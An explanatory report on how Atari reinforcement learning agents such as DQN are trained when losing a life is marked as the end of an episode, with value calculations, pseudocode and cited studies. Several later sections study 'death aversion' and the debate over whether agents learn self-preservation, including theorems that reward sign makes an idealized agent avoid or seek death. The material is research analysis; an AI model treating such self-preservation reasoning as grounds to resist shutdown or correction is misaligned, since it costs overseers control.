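# Treating a lost life as the end of an episode in Atari agent training

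## What are episodes, terminal states and lives in Atari training?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Since about 2012, researchers have tested such agents on games for the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977. Most of these games give the player several lives, and play continues after the player loses one. Many researchers nevertheless trained their agents as if losing a life ended the game. This rule changes the numbers an agent learns from. It also matters to a debate about whether machines come to avoid death without being designed to.

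### Score, lives and game over

In Breakout, the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks at the top. Each brick the ball hits disappears and adds to the score. If the paddle misses, the ball drops off the screen and the player loses a life. The player has five lives, according to *Breakout*, a page in the Farama Foundation's current documentation for the research version of the game. After losing a life, the player respawns, meaning that play resumes with a new ball, and the broken bricks stay broken. The game ends only when the player has lost all five lives.

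The player has to press the fire button to serve the new ball. The Farama Foundation's *Environments* warns that if the player doesn't, the screen stays frozen, no reward comes in and the episode never ends. An agent that has not learned to press fire can therefore get stuck indefinitely.

In Seaquest, the player steers a submarine, torpedoes sharks and enemy submarines, and picks up divers. According to the Farama Foundation's *Seaquest*, the submarine explodes if it hits anything except the player's own divers or fails to surface before its oxygen runs out. The player starts with four lives, one submarine in play and three in reserve, and gains another for every 10,000 points. Early agents seldom scored that much. *Implementing the Deep Q-Network* (Roderick, MacGlashan and Tellex, 2017) compares its own replication with DeepMind's DQN agent, which averaged 5,286 points with a spread of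 about 1,300, so most of DQN's test games would have ended without an extra submarine.

Not every game has lives. In Pong, two paddles trade points until one side wins, and there is nothing to lose except the point.

### What the Arcade Learning Environment reports

*The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) introduced ALE, the software on which most of this research runs. ALE is built on Stella, an open-source emulator of the Atari console. It produces 60 screens a second in real time and up to 6,000 at full speed. Each screen is 160 pixels wide and 210 high, and ALE accepts 18 joystick actions. A layer between Stella and the agent turns each game into a reinforcement learning problem. For this, the layer needs the accumulated score and a signal for whether the game has ended.

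The reward at each step is typically the change in score since the previous frame. An episode is a stretch of play that the learning algorithm treats as self-contained. In the original ALE, an episode began on the first frame after a reset and ended when the game ended, a rule called game-over termination in this report. Users could also end an episode after a fixed number of frames, because a few games might otherwise never finish. In Tennis, an agent could play forever by never serving. Bellemare and colleagues set the limit in their experiments at five minutes of play, or 18,000 frames.

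Lives had no part in this scheme. When an agent drops the ball in Breakout, it receives a reward of 0, the same as on any frame in which the ball hits no brick. Most of the games work this way. Roderick and colleagues observe that almost all of them give positive rewards, and they name Pong as a notable exception because the agent receives a reward of -1 each time the opponent scores. Under the original rule, then, an agent that loses a life misses only the points it would otherwise have scored.

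The current ALE reports the number of lives left separately from the reward and the end-of-episode signals. A researcher who wants a lost life to end the episode has to add that rule, as DeepMind did when it trained the 2015 version of DQN.

### Reward, value and the Q-learning target

The usual mathematical description of such a game is a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, and the reward for each move between states. "Markov" means that those probabilities depend only on the present state and action. Some states are terminal, which means that once the agent reaches one, it can take no further action and collect no further reward.

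An agent that counted only the next reward would play badly, and one that weighted the distant future as heavily as the present would be hard to train. The standard compromise is a discount factor, written γ, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. From time $t$ to the last step $T$ of the episode, the discounted return is

$$R_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots + \gamma^{T-t} r_T$$

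For the 2015 DQN, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, in *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, set γ to 0.99. That sounds close to 1, but the agent chose an action on every fourth frame, or 15 times a second. At that pace a reward loses half its weight in 69 steps, which is less than five seconds. A reward one minute away counts for about a ten-thousandth of its face value. (The score that researchers report at the end is undiscounted. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, note that agents generally score better all the same when they train on the discounted sum.)

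The value of a state is the expected discounted return from that state onward. A Q-value is the expected discounted return from taking a particular action in that state and playing on afterwards. Mnih and colleagues give an example from Pong. While the ball is still some way off, all the actions have Q-values of around 0.7. As it nears the agent's side, the Q-value of "up" stays high and that of "down" falls to -0.9, because moving down would now miss the ball and lose a point. An agent with accurate Q-values can pick the action with the highest Q-value without any further planning.

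The difficulty is getting accurate Q-values, and Q-learning is a method for that. The agent starts with arbitrary estimates. Each time it takes action $a$ in state $s$, receives reward $r$ and lands in state $s'$, the algorithm computes a target $y$ and moves the old estimate some fraction α of the way towards it:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,[\,y - Q(s,a)\,]$$

The target has two cases:

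$$y = \begin{cases} r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') & \text{if } s' \text{ is not terminal} \\ r & \text{if } s' \text{ is terminal} \end{cases}$$

The term $\max_{a'} Q(s',a')$ is the Q-value of the best action available in the next state. Suppose the ball in Breakout has just broken a brick, for a reward of 1, and the agent's estimate of the next state's value is 17. (Mnih and colleagues report about this value for a game in which their agent was clearing the lowest bricks.) The target is 1 + 0.99 × 17, or 17.83. If the last ball drops and the game ends, the reward is 0 and the next state is terminal, so the target is 0, regardless of the Q-values the agent would produce for the next screen.

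In the non-terminal case, the target contains an estimate made one step later, which the algorithm uses to correct the earlier one. This is called bootstrapping, and it lets the agent learn from a single step of play without waiting for the game to end. The effects of rewards, and of mistaken estimates, then spread back to earlier positions. When the agent finds that a position leads to a broken brick, it raises its estimate for that position. The next time it passes through the position before that one, it raises that estimate too, and so on back.

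A terminal state has a future value of zero by definition, so the target for the step that reaches it includes no estimate of future reward. The estimates for earlier states build on that zero. The algorithm identifies terminal states only by a flag in the data, so if a programmer sets the flag while play continues, the algorithm still counts future reward as zero.

### DQN and reward clipping

An Atari game has far too many states for a table with one Q-value per state and action, so DQN (Deep Q-Network) replaces the table with a neural network. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) first tried it on seven games, and the 2015 version played 49. The network takes in the four most recent screens, because a single screen would not show which way the ball is moving, and outputs one Q-value for each action. The screens are first shrunk to 84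 by 84 pixels and converted to greyscale. During play, the program stores every step in a replay memory that holds the most recent million frames. Each entry records the state, the action, the reward, the next state and whether that next state was terminal. The program trains the network on random batches from this memory so that it does not learn from long runs of nearly identical screens. *From Pixels to Actions* (Kumaran and Hassabis, 2015) reports that performance deteriorated severely when DeepMind switched replay off. A second copy of the network, the target network, supplies the Q-values for the training target, and the program updates this copy only at intervals. Without it, every adjustment to the main network would immediately shift the target. After 50 million frames of training per game, equivalent to about 38 days of play, DQN reached more than 75% of a professional human tester's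 score on 29 of the 49 games.

DeepMind also changed the rewards during training. Scores differ enormously in scale between games, and a learning rate that suits a game with single-point rewards may fail in one with rewards in the thousands. Mnih and colleagues therefore replaced every positive reward with 1 and every negative reward with -1, and left zeros alone. This is called reward clipping, and the 2015 agent used it too. According to Machado and colleagues, some agents instead divide all rewards by the size of the first non-zero reward they receive, which preserves the proportions between large and small rewards. Clipping loses those proportions. In Seaquest, for example, an enemy is worth more points late in the game than early on, but an agent trained with clipping receives 1 for either. It learns to score often, which may not produce the highest score, and Mnih and colleagues acknowledged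 that this could hurt performance. Test scores came from the unmodified games. Clipping doesn't directly affect how a lost life is rewarded, because a reward of 0 stays 0.

### Death aversion

Death aversion is a trained agent's tendency to avoid losing lives, whatever causes that tendency. In Breakout, for example, a trained agent hurries the paddle under the ball. The term covers only behaviour that an observer could measure, such as by comparing how long the agent keeps each life with how long an agent that presses buttons at random does. It doesn't imply that the agent fears death, wants to go on, or distinguishes a lost life from any other event that lowers its Q-values.

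The definition is thin because one can infer little about an agent's motive from the fact that it avoids death. In Breakout, the player scores by keeping the ball in play, so an agent trained only to break bricks would return the ball too. Seaquest separates survival from scoring a little better, because surfacing for air takes time away from shooting, though a submarine that has exploded can't score either. Even an untrained program can look cautious. Bellemare and colleagues tested a simple search that ran the emulator forward by about a third of a second, compared the possible sequences of actions and took the one with the highest discounted reward. They found that in many games this was enough to "collect immediate rewards and avoid death but little else".

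People disagree about why trained game agents avoid dying. Some take the avoidance as evidence that self-preservation arises from learning alone, a reading that fits Kumaran and Hassabis's description of DQN as having only the screen pixels, the available actions and the game score to go on. Others reply that the designers put the avoidance there, through a training rule that treats a lost life as if nothing came after it. Roderick and colleagues, who rebuilt DQN and had to reproduce that rule to match its results, call it additional information given to the agent.

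## How does ending an episode at each lost life work, and where did it come from?

Life-loss termination marks every lost life as a terminal state. The 2015 DQN paper describes it in one sentence of the Methods section, and the 2013 paper does not mention lives. The details come mostly from DeepMind's code and from programmers who later rebuilt the agent or packaged the rule for others to use.

### What DeepMind reported in 2013 and 2015

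In 2013, Mnih and colleagues stressed that their network learned only from the video, the reward, the terminal signals and the set of possible actions, and was "not privy to the internal state of the emulator". The only change to the games that they reported was reward clipping. Since ALE's own terminal signal came at the end of a game, the 2013 agent probably trained on episodes that ended only at game over.

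The paper's wording is ambiguous, though, because "terminal signals" could also cover a signal that the programmers had derived from the life counter. The formal definitions don't resolve the ambiguity. Mnih and colleagues define the return as a sum that runs until the game terminates, and they kept that definition in 2015, when their training episodes ended with each life. The scores don't resolve it either. DQN's average in Seaquest rose from 1,705 in the first paper to 5,286 in the second, but for the second paper DeepMind also trained for five times as many frames, enlarged the network and added the target network.

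In their 2015 paper, directly after the passage on reward clipping, Mnih and colleagues write that in games with a life counter the emulator also sends the number of lives left, which is used "to mark the end of an episode during training". They give no reason for the rule and don't compare training with and without it. They list the life count among the prior knowledge built into their setup, along with the game's score, the number of actions (though not what each one does) and the fact that the input consists of images.

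The paper mentions the life count only in its Methods section. The abstract says the agent received only the pixels and the game score, and the closing discussion says it had only the inputs a human player would have. Both are fair descriptions of the network's inputs, which never include the life count. The count affects training through the terminal flag, which determines the target that the network learns to match. But someone reading only the main text would not learn that DeepMind's programmers had singled out the loss of a life as an event for the agent to learn from.

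In *DQN 3.0* (DeepMind Technologies, 2016), the source code for the 2015 experiments, a package called AleWrap connects the agent to DeepMind's own version of ALE. AleWrap checks the life counter and passes the result to the agent as a yes-or-no terminal flag. At each step of play, the agent's main function takes in this flag, a reward and a screen, plus two settings for test runs.

In test mode, according to a comment in the same code, "episodes don't end when losing a life". After every 250,000 training steps, the program stopped learning and played 125,000 steps with 5% of its actions chosen at random. It averaged the scores of the games it completed and kept a copy of the network whenever that average beat all earlier ones. For the published results, each trained agent played 30 games of up to five minutes. The program computed no learning targets during test games, so the terminal flag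 only marked where one game's score ended and the next one's began. Ending episodes at lost lives during training could therefore change how well an agent played, but researchers still counted points over whole games.

### The rule step by step

The version that most programmers meet is a piece of software called EpisodicLifeEnv. Stable-Baselines3's *Atari Wrappers*, a page of documentation for a widely used library of reinforcement learning algorithms, describes it as making the end of a life equal to the end of an episode while resetting only when the game is truly over. In outline, training with such a rule looks like this:

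```
screen = emulator.reset()
lives_before = emulator.lives()

repeat until training ends:
    action = agent.choose(screen)
    next_screen, reward, game_over = emulator.step(action)

    lives_now = emulator.lives()
    life_lost = (0 < lives_now < lives_before)
    terminal  = game_over or life_lost

    memory.store(screen, action, reward, next_screen, terminal)
    lives_before = lives_now

    if game_over:
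        screen = emulator.reset()
        lives_before = emulator.lives()
    else:
        screen = next_screen
```

After each action, the program compares the life counter with its value at the previous step. If the number has fallen, the program stores the step in the replay memory with the terminal flag set. It then continues from wherever the game puts the player next, and restarts the emulator only after a real game over.

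The program has to compare the current number of lives with the number at the previous step, not at the start of the game, because some games award extra lives. If a Seaquest player goes from three lives to four and then loses one, a comparison with the original three would miss the death. The program also checks that the counter is above zero before treating a lost life as the end of an episode, because in Q\*bert the counter can stay at zero for a few frames before the emulator reports that the game is over. Without this check, the program could record two endings for one death.

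ALE stored the number of lives for each game, but at first it did not send this number to every program that connected to it. Roderick and colleagues, who ran their copy of DQN from Java, had to modify ALE's interface to send the life count along with the screen, the reward and the terminal signal.

In a game of Breakout, the steps that matter would enter the replay memory as follows.

| Event | Life counter | Reward | Terminal flag | What the emulator does |
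|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ball breaks a brick | 5 | 1 | 0 | Plays on |
| The ball drops | 5 → 4 | 0 | 1 | Plays on with a new ball |
| The new ball breaks a brick | 4 | 1 | 0 | Plays on |
| The last ball drops | 1 → 0 | 0 | 1 | Restarts the game |

Under game-over termination, only the flag in the second row of the table would change, to 0. With life-loss termination, the game goes into the memory as five episodes.

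What the flag does later, when the program draws that step from memory and trains on it, is visible in a single line of *DQN 3.0*. The program computes the error it is about to correct as

$$\delta = r + (1 - \text{terminal}) \, \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)$$

This combines the two cases of the Q-learning target in one expression. On a step where the agent loses a life, the program still uses the target network to compute a Q-value for every action on the next screen, then multiplies the highest by zero.

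EpisodicLifeEnv gets the same result without changing the learning algorithm. Such algorithms usually access ALE through Gym, a standard interface with two main commands: "step" carries out an action and returns the result, and "reset" starts a new episode. EpisodicLifeEnv is a wrapper, meaning that it sits between the learning algorithm and the game and alters what passes between them. When the agent loses a life, the wrapper reports that the episode has ended, and the algorithm calls "reset" as it would after any episode. If lives remain, the wrapper doesn't forward the call, but takes one idle action in the current game and returns the next screen. The algorithm can't distinguish a lost life from the end of a game through these two commands alone. Another reinforcement learning library, garage, contains a wrapper that behaves the same way.

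Treating each life as an episode can also trigger other routines that programmers attach to the start of an episode. DQN's training episodes began with up to 30 frames in which the agent did nothing, so that it would not always see the same frames. With life-loss termination, this pause of up to half a second also followed each lost life. Stable-Baselines3 has a second wrapper, FireResetEnv, that presses fire at the start of an episode. If a programmer puts it around EpisodicLifeEnv, it serves the new ball in Breakout after every lost life, so the agent never has to learn to do this.

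The Stable-Baselines3 page credits the rule to DeepMind and gives the reason as "it helps value estimation", but it doesn't explain how or cite an experiment. PyTorch's *Source code for torchrl.envs.transforms.gym_transforms* gives the same reason for a similar tool and also credits DeepMind. The wording is so close that one text probably derives from the other, or both from a common source, so the PyTorch page shouldn't count as independent support. Roderick and colleagues assume that DeepMind adopted the rule to increase performance, which is likely, but the 2015 paper doesn't say so.

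### Flag, reset and memory

Researchers use phrases such as "terminal on life loss" for procedures that differ in what happens after a life is lost. In the simplest variant, the program only sets the flag and play continues, as in the pseudocode above. In the alternative, the program restarts the emulator after every lost life, so each game effectively has one life.

*Beyond The Rainbow* (Clark, Towers and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a faster descendant of DQN that trains on a desktop computer, distinguishes two settings. With "life information", the replay memory receives a terminal flag when the agent loses a life, but the episode does not reset, so the agent still experiences later parts of the game. With "terminal on loss of life", the episode does reset. The paper's main results use neither setting. These names are not standard. Stable-Baselines3 has a similarly named option, `terminal_on_life_loss`,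 that leaves the emulator running. Anyone comparing two experiments therefore has to check what the emulator did after a lost life.

DeepMind's code can cause the same confusion because, after a terminal flag, its training loop calls a function named `nextRandomGame`, which sounds like a full restart. Two accounts suggest that play continues after a lost life. The Stable-Baselines3 page attributes to DeepMind a rule that resets only at game over, and Roderick and colleagues describe each new life in Breakout as beginning with the wall that the previous one left behind.

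For an agent like DQN, which takes in only the last four screens, the choice between these two is the main consideration. But some later agents have a recurrent network, which carries an internal memory from one step to the next. Their programs normally clear this memory at the end of an episode, because nothing that happened in one game helps in the next. If a lost life counts as the end of an episode, the flag both removes future reward from the target and wipes the memory. Wiping the memory makes little sense when the game is about to continue. An agent that has explored several rooms of a maze before dying could still use what it learned about them, provided that the maze stays the same.

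A further variant therefore blocks bootstrapping at the lost life but treats the steps before and after it as one unbroken sequence, letting the memory continue across it.

| Rule | Future reward in the target for the fatal step | Emulator after a lost life | Memory of a recurrent agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game-over termination | Counts | Plays on | Carries over |
| Flag only | Is zero | Plays on | Usually starts blank |
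| Full reset | Is zero | Restarts the game | Starts blank |
| Blocked bootstrapping, unbroken sequence | Is zero | Plays on | Carries over |

In agents that look several steps ahead, the flag also has to exclude rewards that come after the lost life. Clark and colleagues' agent adds three steps of reward to its own estimate of what follows. If it loses a life on the first of those steps, the next two rewards belong to the new life. The program has to leave out both those rewards and the estimate. Otherwise, part of the new life's reward would count toward the value of the action that ended the previous life.

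### Where the next episode starts

When play continues after a lost life, the next episode begins where the last one stopped. Roderick and colleagues point out that the starting position then depends on how well the agent has been playing. In Breakout, their example, an agent that broke many bricks before losing the ball starts its next life facing a thinner wall than an agent that broke few.

In an invented example where each life is an episode, a weak agent that breaks 3 bricks with each ball starts its five lives with 0, 3, 6, 9 and 12 bricks missing, an average of 6. A better agent that breaks 20 starts with 0, 20, 40, 60 and 80 missing, an average of 40. As an agent improves during training, its episodes therefore start with more bricks missing on average. If episodes ended only at game over, or if the game fully reset after each life, every episode would start with the wall intact.

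Roderick and colleagues' conclusion that the process is "no longer Markovian" seems too strong, because given the present state and action, the ball bounces off a half-empty wall the same way no matter who emptied it. The distribution of starting states does depend on the agent, whereas the usual theory treats it as a fixed part of the problem. This has little effect on Q-learning itself, since each target involves one step of play and doesn't depend on where the episode began. The flag also doesn't add any positions to the replay memory. An agent that played the same way under game-over termination would encounter the same half-empty walls and store the same screens, without the label that makes some of them the start of an episode.

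The drift matters more for measurements taken per episode. The average score for a single life mixes lives that began with a full wall and lives that began with most of it gone, in proportions that change as the agent learns. When that average changes, researchers can't tell how much of the change is due to the agent's skill and how much to its starting position. Whole-game scores avoid this problem because every game starts with the same wall.

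Restarting the emulator after each lost life would also make every episode start from the same position, but the weak agent in the example would then never see a wall with more than 3 bricks missing until it got better at keeping a single ball in play. If the game continues instead, the agent sees as many as 15 missing in a game and can practise on positions that it could not yet reach with one ball. According to the Stable-Baselines3 documentation, the environment resets only at game over so that all states remain reachable even though each life counts as an episode. The feature that Roderick and colleagues list as a theoretical flaw therefore also lets a weak agent see the later parts of a game.

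Under this arrangement, the agent can't learn that its actions in one life can affect the next. A good strategy in Breakout is to dig a tunnel through one side of the wall so that the ball gets behind it and breaks bricks from above. In the game that Mnih and colleagues chart in the 2015 paper, DQN's value estimate rises to about 21 when it is about to break through and to more than 23 once the ball is behind the wall. If an agent finishes such a tunnel and then immediately loses the ball, its next life starts with the tunnel already open, and the bricks it breaks through that opening are partly a result of the earlier digging. But because the lost life is marked as terminal, none of that later reward can raise the Q-values of the moves that opened the tunnel.

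## How does the terminal signal change the value of dying?

Treating the loss of a life as terminal removes the discounted value of the next state from the learning target for that step and leaves the rest of the target unchanged. In most Atari games this value is positive, so removing it acts as a penalty for dying, and the larger the value, the larger the penalty. If the agent is expected to lose points after that step, the value is negative and removing it acts as a reward.

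### The missing term as a penalty

Let $s'$ be the state in which the player respawns and $V(s')$ the Q-value of the best action there. The target for the fatal step is $r + \gamma V(s')$ under game-over termination and only $r$ under life-loss termination. A programmer could get the second target without setting any flag, by subtracting $\gamma V(s')$ from the reward:

$$[\,r - \gamma V(s')\,] + \gamma V(s') = r$$

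Setting the flag therefore has the same effect as subtracting $\gamma V(s')$ from the reward when a life is lost. For a Breakout agent that values the start of the next ball at 17, this penalty is 16.83, while the reward for breaking a brick is 1.

The terminal flag's penalty for dying changes during training. It is small while the agent expects few points from its next life, and it grows as the agent gets better at scoring. A penalty written into the reward by hand would usually be a fixed number, and reward clipping would limit its size to 1. Clipping applies only to the reward $r$, so it doesn't limit the flag's penalty.

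The same equivalence appears in robotics. In *ReBound*, Honda, Kada and Hosogaya (2026) trained a one-tenth-scale car to race around a track. After a collision, a separate controller backs the car away from the wall and driving resumes, but the standard method marks the collision as terminal. Honda and colleagues call the result a "hidden collision penalty" because it appears nowhere in the reward function. They show that it equals the value of driving on after the recovery, discounted for the time the recovery takes. A quicker recovery therefore makes the penalty larger, because the lost value is discounted less.

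Roderick and colleagues say that life-loss termination signals to the agent that losing a life "should be avoided at all costs", because rewards in Atari games are mostly positive. But the value lost by dying is finite, so an agent would still accept death in exchange for a large enough immediate reward. With clipping, no single reward exceeds 1, so this would seldom happen to an agent that scores well. The argument also holds only if the future value $V(s')$ is positive. If it is zero, the terminal flag changes nothing, and if it is negative, the flag removes a loss and makes dying more attractive than it would be without the flag.

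The flag may also speed up learning. *The Curse of Diversity in Ensemble-Based Exploration* (2024) suggests that ending episodes at lost lives "may help the agent quickly learn the significance of death". This is plausible because the flag sets the future value of every fatal step to zero in the learning targets, starting with the first training batch. Without it, only the last death in each game has that fixed value, and the agent needs a fair estimate of the last life's value before it can accurately estimate the value of the second-to-last.

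### What a life is worth in a simple game

In an example game, the agent earns 0.1 points per decision, about what a Breakout player would get by breaking one brick every ten decisions. The agent has a fixed probability $h$ = 0.005 of losing a life at each decision, so a life lasts 200 decisions on average, or 13 seconds at the rate at which DQN makes decisions. The discount factor γ is 0.99. The agent can see how many lives it has left, and a new life starts immediately when the old one ends.

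Let $V_k$ be the value of having $k$ lives, including the one in play. After each decision the agent either still has $k$ lives or has $k-1$:

$$V_k = r + \gamma\,[\,(1-h)V_k + hV_{k-1}\,], \qquad V_0 = 0$$

Solving for $V_k$ gives

$$V_k = \frac{r + \gamma h V_{k-1}}{1-\gamma(1-h)} \approx 6.69 + 0.331\,V_{k-1}$$

Value that comes after the current life is multiplied by an average discount of 0.331, so each additional life adds about a third as much value as the one before it. The first life is worth 6.69, and the next four add 2.21, 0.73, 0.24 and 0.08.

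Under life-loss termination, rewards after the next death don't count, so the value is 6.69 no matter how many lives remain. The table shows the value lost when the agent loses a life, which is the value of the next position if the agent survives minus its value if the agent dies.

| Lives before the death | Value under game-over termination | Cost of the death, game-over termination | Cost of the death, life-loss termination |
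|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9.96 | 0.08 | 6.69 |
| 4 | 9.88 | 0.24 | 6.69 |
| 3 | 9.64 | 0.73 | 6.69 |
| 2 | 8.90 | 2.21 | 6.69 |
| 1 | 6.69 | 6.69 | 6.69 |

With five lives left, the loss in value from dying is about 83 times as large under life-loss termination as under game-over termination. The loss is the same under both rules when the agent has one life left, because losing that life ends the game.

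The figure of 0.08 is low for a fifth of the game because an agent that loses its first life keeps scoring with its second. The agent loses only play at the end of the game, which comes one life sooner, and discounting has already reduced the value of that play to almost nothing.

The terminal flag lowers the value of dying by $\gamma V(s')$, but the gap between the values of surviving and dying grows by less than that. On the first death, the flag removes 9.88 of future value. It also lowers the value of surviving from 9.96 to 6.69, because an agent that survives will later meet a flagged death. The gap therefore grows by 6.61.

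Each life is worth 20 undiscounted points, from 200 decisions at 0.1 points each. Both termination rules understate this value, and game-over termination understates it far more for early lives. Suppose the agent can take a shot that earns 1 extra point but adds a 20% chance of dying. With five lives left, that risk lowers its expected discounted return by about 0.02 under game-over termination and 1.32 under life-loss termination. An agent trained with game-over termination therefore takes the shot, while one trained with life-loss termination declines it. Declining is the right choice for the actual score, since the shot gains 1 point but loses 4 on average. The life-loss agent gets this right even though its training wrongly treats each lost life as the end of the game.

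Pohlen, Piot and colleagues (2018) make a similar point in a note on their training setup in *Observe and Look Further*. They write that most researchers end the episode at a lost life, which "naturally makes the agent risk averse" because an action that ends the episode has a value of 0. Economists use "risk averse" for someone who accepts a lower average return in exchange for less variation. The agent here still maximises an average return, but one that stops at the first death. Pohlen and colleagues don't mention that a value of 0 deters the agent only if the alternatives are worth more than 0.

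They themselves trained with game-over termination because their agent learned partly from recordings of an expert human player who had been allowed to play on after losing a life. They also raised γ from 0.99 to 0.999. In the simple game, this change alone increases the value lost with the first of five lives from 0.08 to 8.04 under game-over termination, or from 0.8% of the agent's total value to 13%. The agent would now turn down the risky shot even without a life-loss flag. Under life-loss termination, the loss would be 16.68. So an agent's indifference to its early deaths comes as much from the discount factor as from the termination rule.

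### Hidden life counters and respawn pauses

The example assumes that the agent can see its remaining lives. Breakout displays the number above the wall, but DQN receives a shrunken image in which that digit covers a few pixels, and its network may not make use of them. If the agent can't distinguish its first ball from its last, it learns a single value for all five. One death in five then ends the game, and the agent can't predict which:

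$$\bar V = r + \gamma\,[\,(1-h)\bar V + \tfrac{4}{5}h\bar V\,] \approx 9.10$$

With life-loss termination, the agent loses a fifth of that, or 1.82, at every death. This is more than 20 times what an agent that reads the counter loses at its first death without life-loss termination, and about a quarter of what it loses at its last. Under life-loss termination, it makes no difference whether the agent can see the counter, because every life has the same value.

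Many games also stop for a moment after a death. Suppose the agent earns nothing for 30 decisions, or two seconds, before its next life begins. Discounting then multiplies the value of that life by $0.99^{30}$, or 0.74, and losing the first of five lives lowers the agent's value by 2.32 under game-over termination instead of 0.08. About 2.30 of this loss comes from waiting and 0.02 from having one life fewer. A two-second pause therefore deters dying about a third as much as the flag does, without any special rule for death. The same pause after a harmless event would deter the agent from that event just as much. In Breakout, the pause lasts until the agent presses fire, so an agent that is slow to serve loses more value with each lost ball.

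Honda and colleagues measured a comparable effect in simulation, also with γ at 0.99. Their car took 38 steps on average to recover from a collision, and that delay alone should reduce the value after a collision by 32%. They found that the target fell from about 26 by about one third when it included rewards from after the recovery, and almost to zero when they marked the collision as terminal.

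However, the estimates of the network they trained on the terminal target fell much less steeply than the target did just before a collision. A neural network tends to give similar values to similar inputs, and the car's sensor readings a moment before a crash resemble those from a near miss. The figures in the table also assume perfect estimates. DQN has to distinguish a near miss from a lost ball by a few pixels, so it could learn a weaker deterrent than the table shows.

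### When the future is worth nothing, or less

In Montezuma's Revenge, losing a life can matter little to an agent with no future reward in reach. The player explores a maze full of monsters and traps, where points are rare. *Playing Atari Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Human Checkpoint Replay* (2016) describes a version of DQN that practised from positions saved during human play. It learned to collect nearby rewards, such as the key in the first room, but not to avoid monsters. The paper attributes this mostly to the absence of negative rewards, since the score doesn't drop when the player dies. But Breakout doesn't deduct points for a lost ball either, so that can't be the whole explanation. A likelier explanation is that the agent also expected almost no further reward after collecting the nearby one, because it hadn't learned to reach any others. Dying therefore reduced its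 expected reward very little under either termination rule. In Private Eye, where the score does drop when the player runs into certain objects, the same kind of agent learned to dodge them even when they moved fast and unpredictably.

If the reward in the simple game is -0.1 per decision, every value changes sign. Five lives are now worth -9.96 and one life is worth -6.69. Losing the first life raises the agent's value by 0.08 under game-over termination and by 6.69 under life-loss termination, so the life-loss flag now strongly encourages dying, which it discouraged when the reward was positive.

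Ending episodes only at game over still leaves an incentive to die, because the real end of the game also has a value of zero. An agent that could die at will would do best to lose all five lives in a row, for a total of -0.49. With life-loss termination, it would need only one death, for a total of -0.10. That makes the escape immediate and easy to discover, whereas an agent trained with game-over termination has to learn that five deaths lead to it.

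Kobayashi (2023), in *Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State for Temporal-difference Learning with Mis-designed Reward*, produced this behaviour in an experiment. The task was to balance a double pendulum, and the episode ended when it fell. The task normally gives a positive reward at every step. Kobayashi subtracted 10 from each reward, which made them all negative, and trained 12 agents with each of two algorithms. In one simulator, agents with the original rewards averaged 5,501 under one algorithm and 8,662 under the other. With the shifted rewards, they averaged 36 under both, which means they let the pendulum fall almost at once.

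Kobayashi then tried a physical robot with five joints that hung from a bar and had to swing as widely as it could. All its rewards were negative, and the episode ended if a motor drew too much current. The robot learned to overload its motors as quickly as possible.

Kobayashi treats these results as failures of learning, arguing that adding a constant to every reward shouldn't change the best policy. That principle doesn't hold when the agent can influence how long the episode lasts. The pendulum agent would have received a small penalty at every step until it fell, so it seems to have learned a good policy for a badly posed problem.

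Pitfall! is the Atari game closest to this case. The player has three lives and searches a jungle for treasure, losing a life to crocodiles, scorpions and tar pits, and points to rolling logs and open holes. According to *Go-Explore* (2019), the deductions are common and can be as small as 1 point, while treasures are rare and worth 2,000 to 5,000 points. The paper reports that reward clipping, which turns each deduction into -1 and each treasure into 1, makes learning nearly impossible. *Fast Exploration with Simplified Models and Approximately Optimistic Planning* (2018) reports that no earlier method had achieved a positive reward in the game without human demonstrations.

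An agent that has not yet learned to play Pitfall! well can therefore expect a negative return. If it loses points on one decision in ten, its average clipped reward is -0.1 per decision, as in the example. If losing a life ends the episode, falling into a tar pit would then be its most valuable action.

This incentive probably doesn't last. The game deducts points for touching logs and falling into holes, not for the passing of time, although *Memory Based Trajectory-conditioned Policies for Learning from Sparse Rewards* (2019) calls the deductions a time-step penalty. An agent can avoid them by standing still in a spot where nothing hits it. That spot has a value of zero, so dying is no better. An agent trained this way would be more likely to hide than to seek death. Pohlen and colleagues' agent, trained with unclipped rewards, human demonstrations and game-over termination, scored 3,997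 points, against 6,464 for an average human player.

### Death and the sign of the reward in general

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, proved the general version of this result. They studied AIXI, a mathematically idealized agent that can learn any computable environment but that nobody could build, and a variant that knows its environment from the start. At each step, the agent receives a percept, made up of an observation and a reward. In these models, the probabilities of all possible next percepts may add up to less than 1. Martin and colleagues interpret the shortfall as the probability that the agent dies, since an agent that receives no percept can take no further action.

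They first show that this kind of death is equivalent to entering a state that the agent can never leave and in which every reward is 0. The equivalence holds for any policy, so an agent that maximises value behaves the same way in both cases. A programmer who sets a terminal flag when a life is lost in Atari therefore gives death a value of 0, whether or not they think of it that way.

Certain death has a value of exactly 0, which leads to two theorems about the variant that knows its environment. If rewards are never negative and at least one available action has a nonzero value, the agent won't take an action that leads to certain death, because another action is worth more than 0. If all rewards are negative and an action that leads to certain death is available, the agent will take it, because the alternatives are worth less than 0.

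In an environment without death, adding the same constant to every reward would not change the agent's behavior, because the value of every option would shift by the same amount. When the agent can die, adding a constant can change its behavior, because the value of death stays at 0 while the other values shift. Martin and colleagues conclude that the range of the rewards determines how strongly the agent tries to preserve itself. Death is the worst possible outcome when rewards run from 0 to 1, and the best when they run from -1 to 0. They tentatively suggest that designers could use negative rewards to build an agent that destroys itself once it becomes capable enough to be dangerous.

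Other parts of their analysis don't carry over to Atari. AIXI can never observe its own death, so the longer it survives, the more confident it becomes that its environment is safe. An Atari agent doesn't have this problem, because its replay memory includes thousands of its own deaths.

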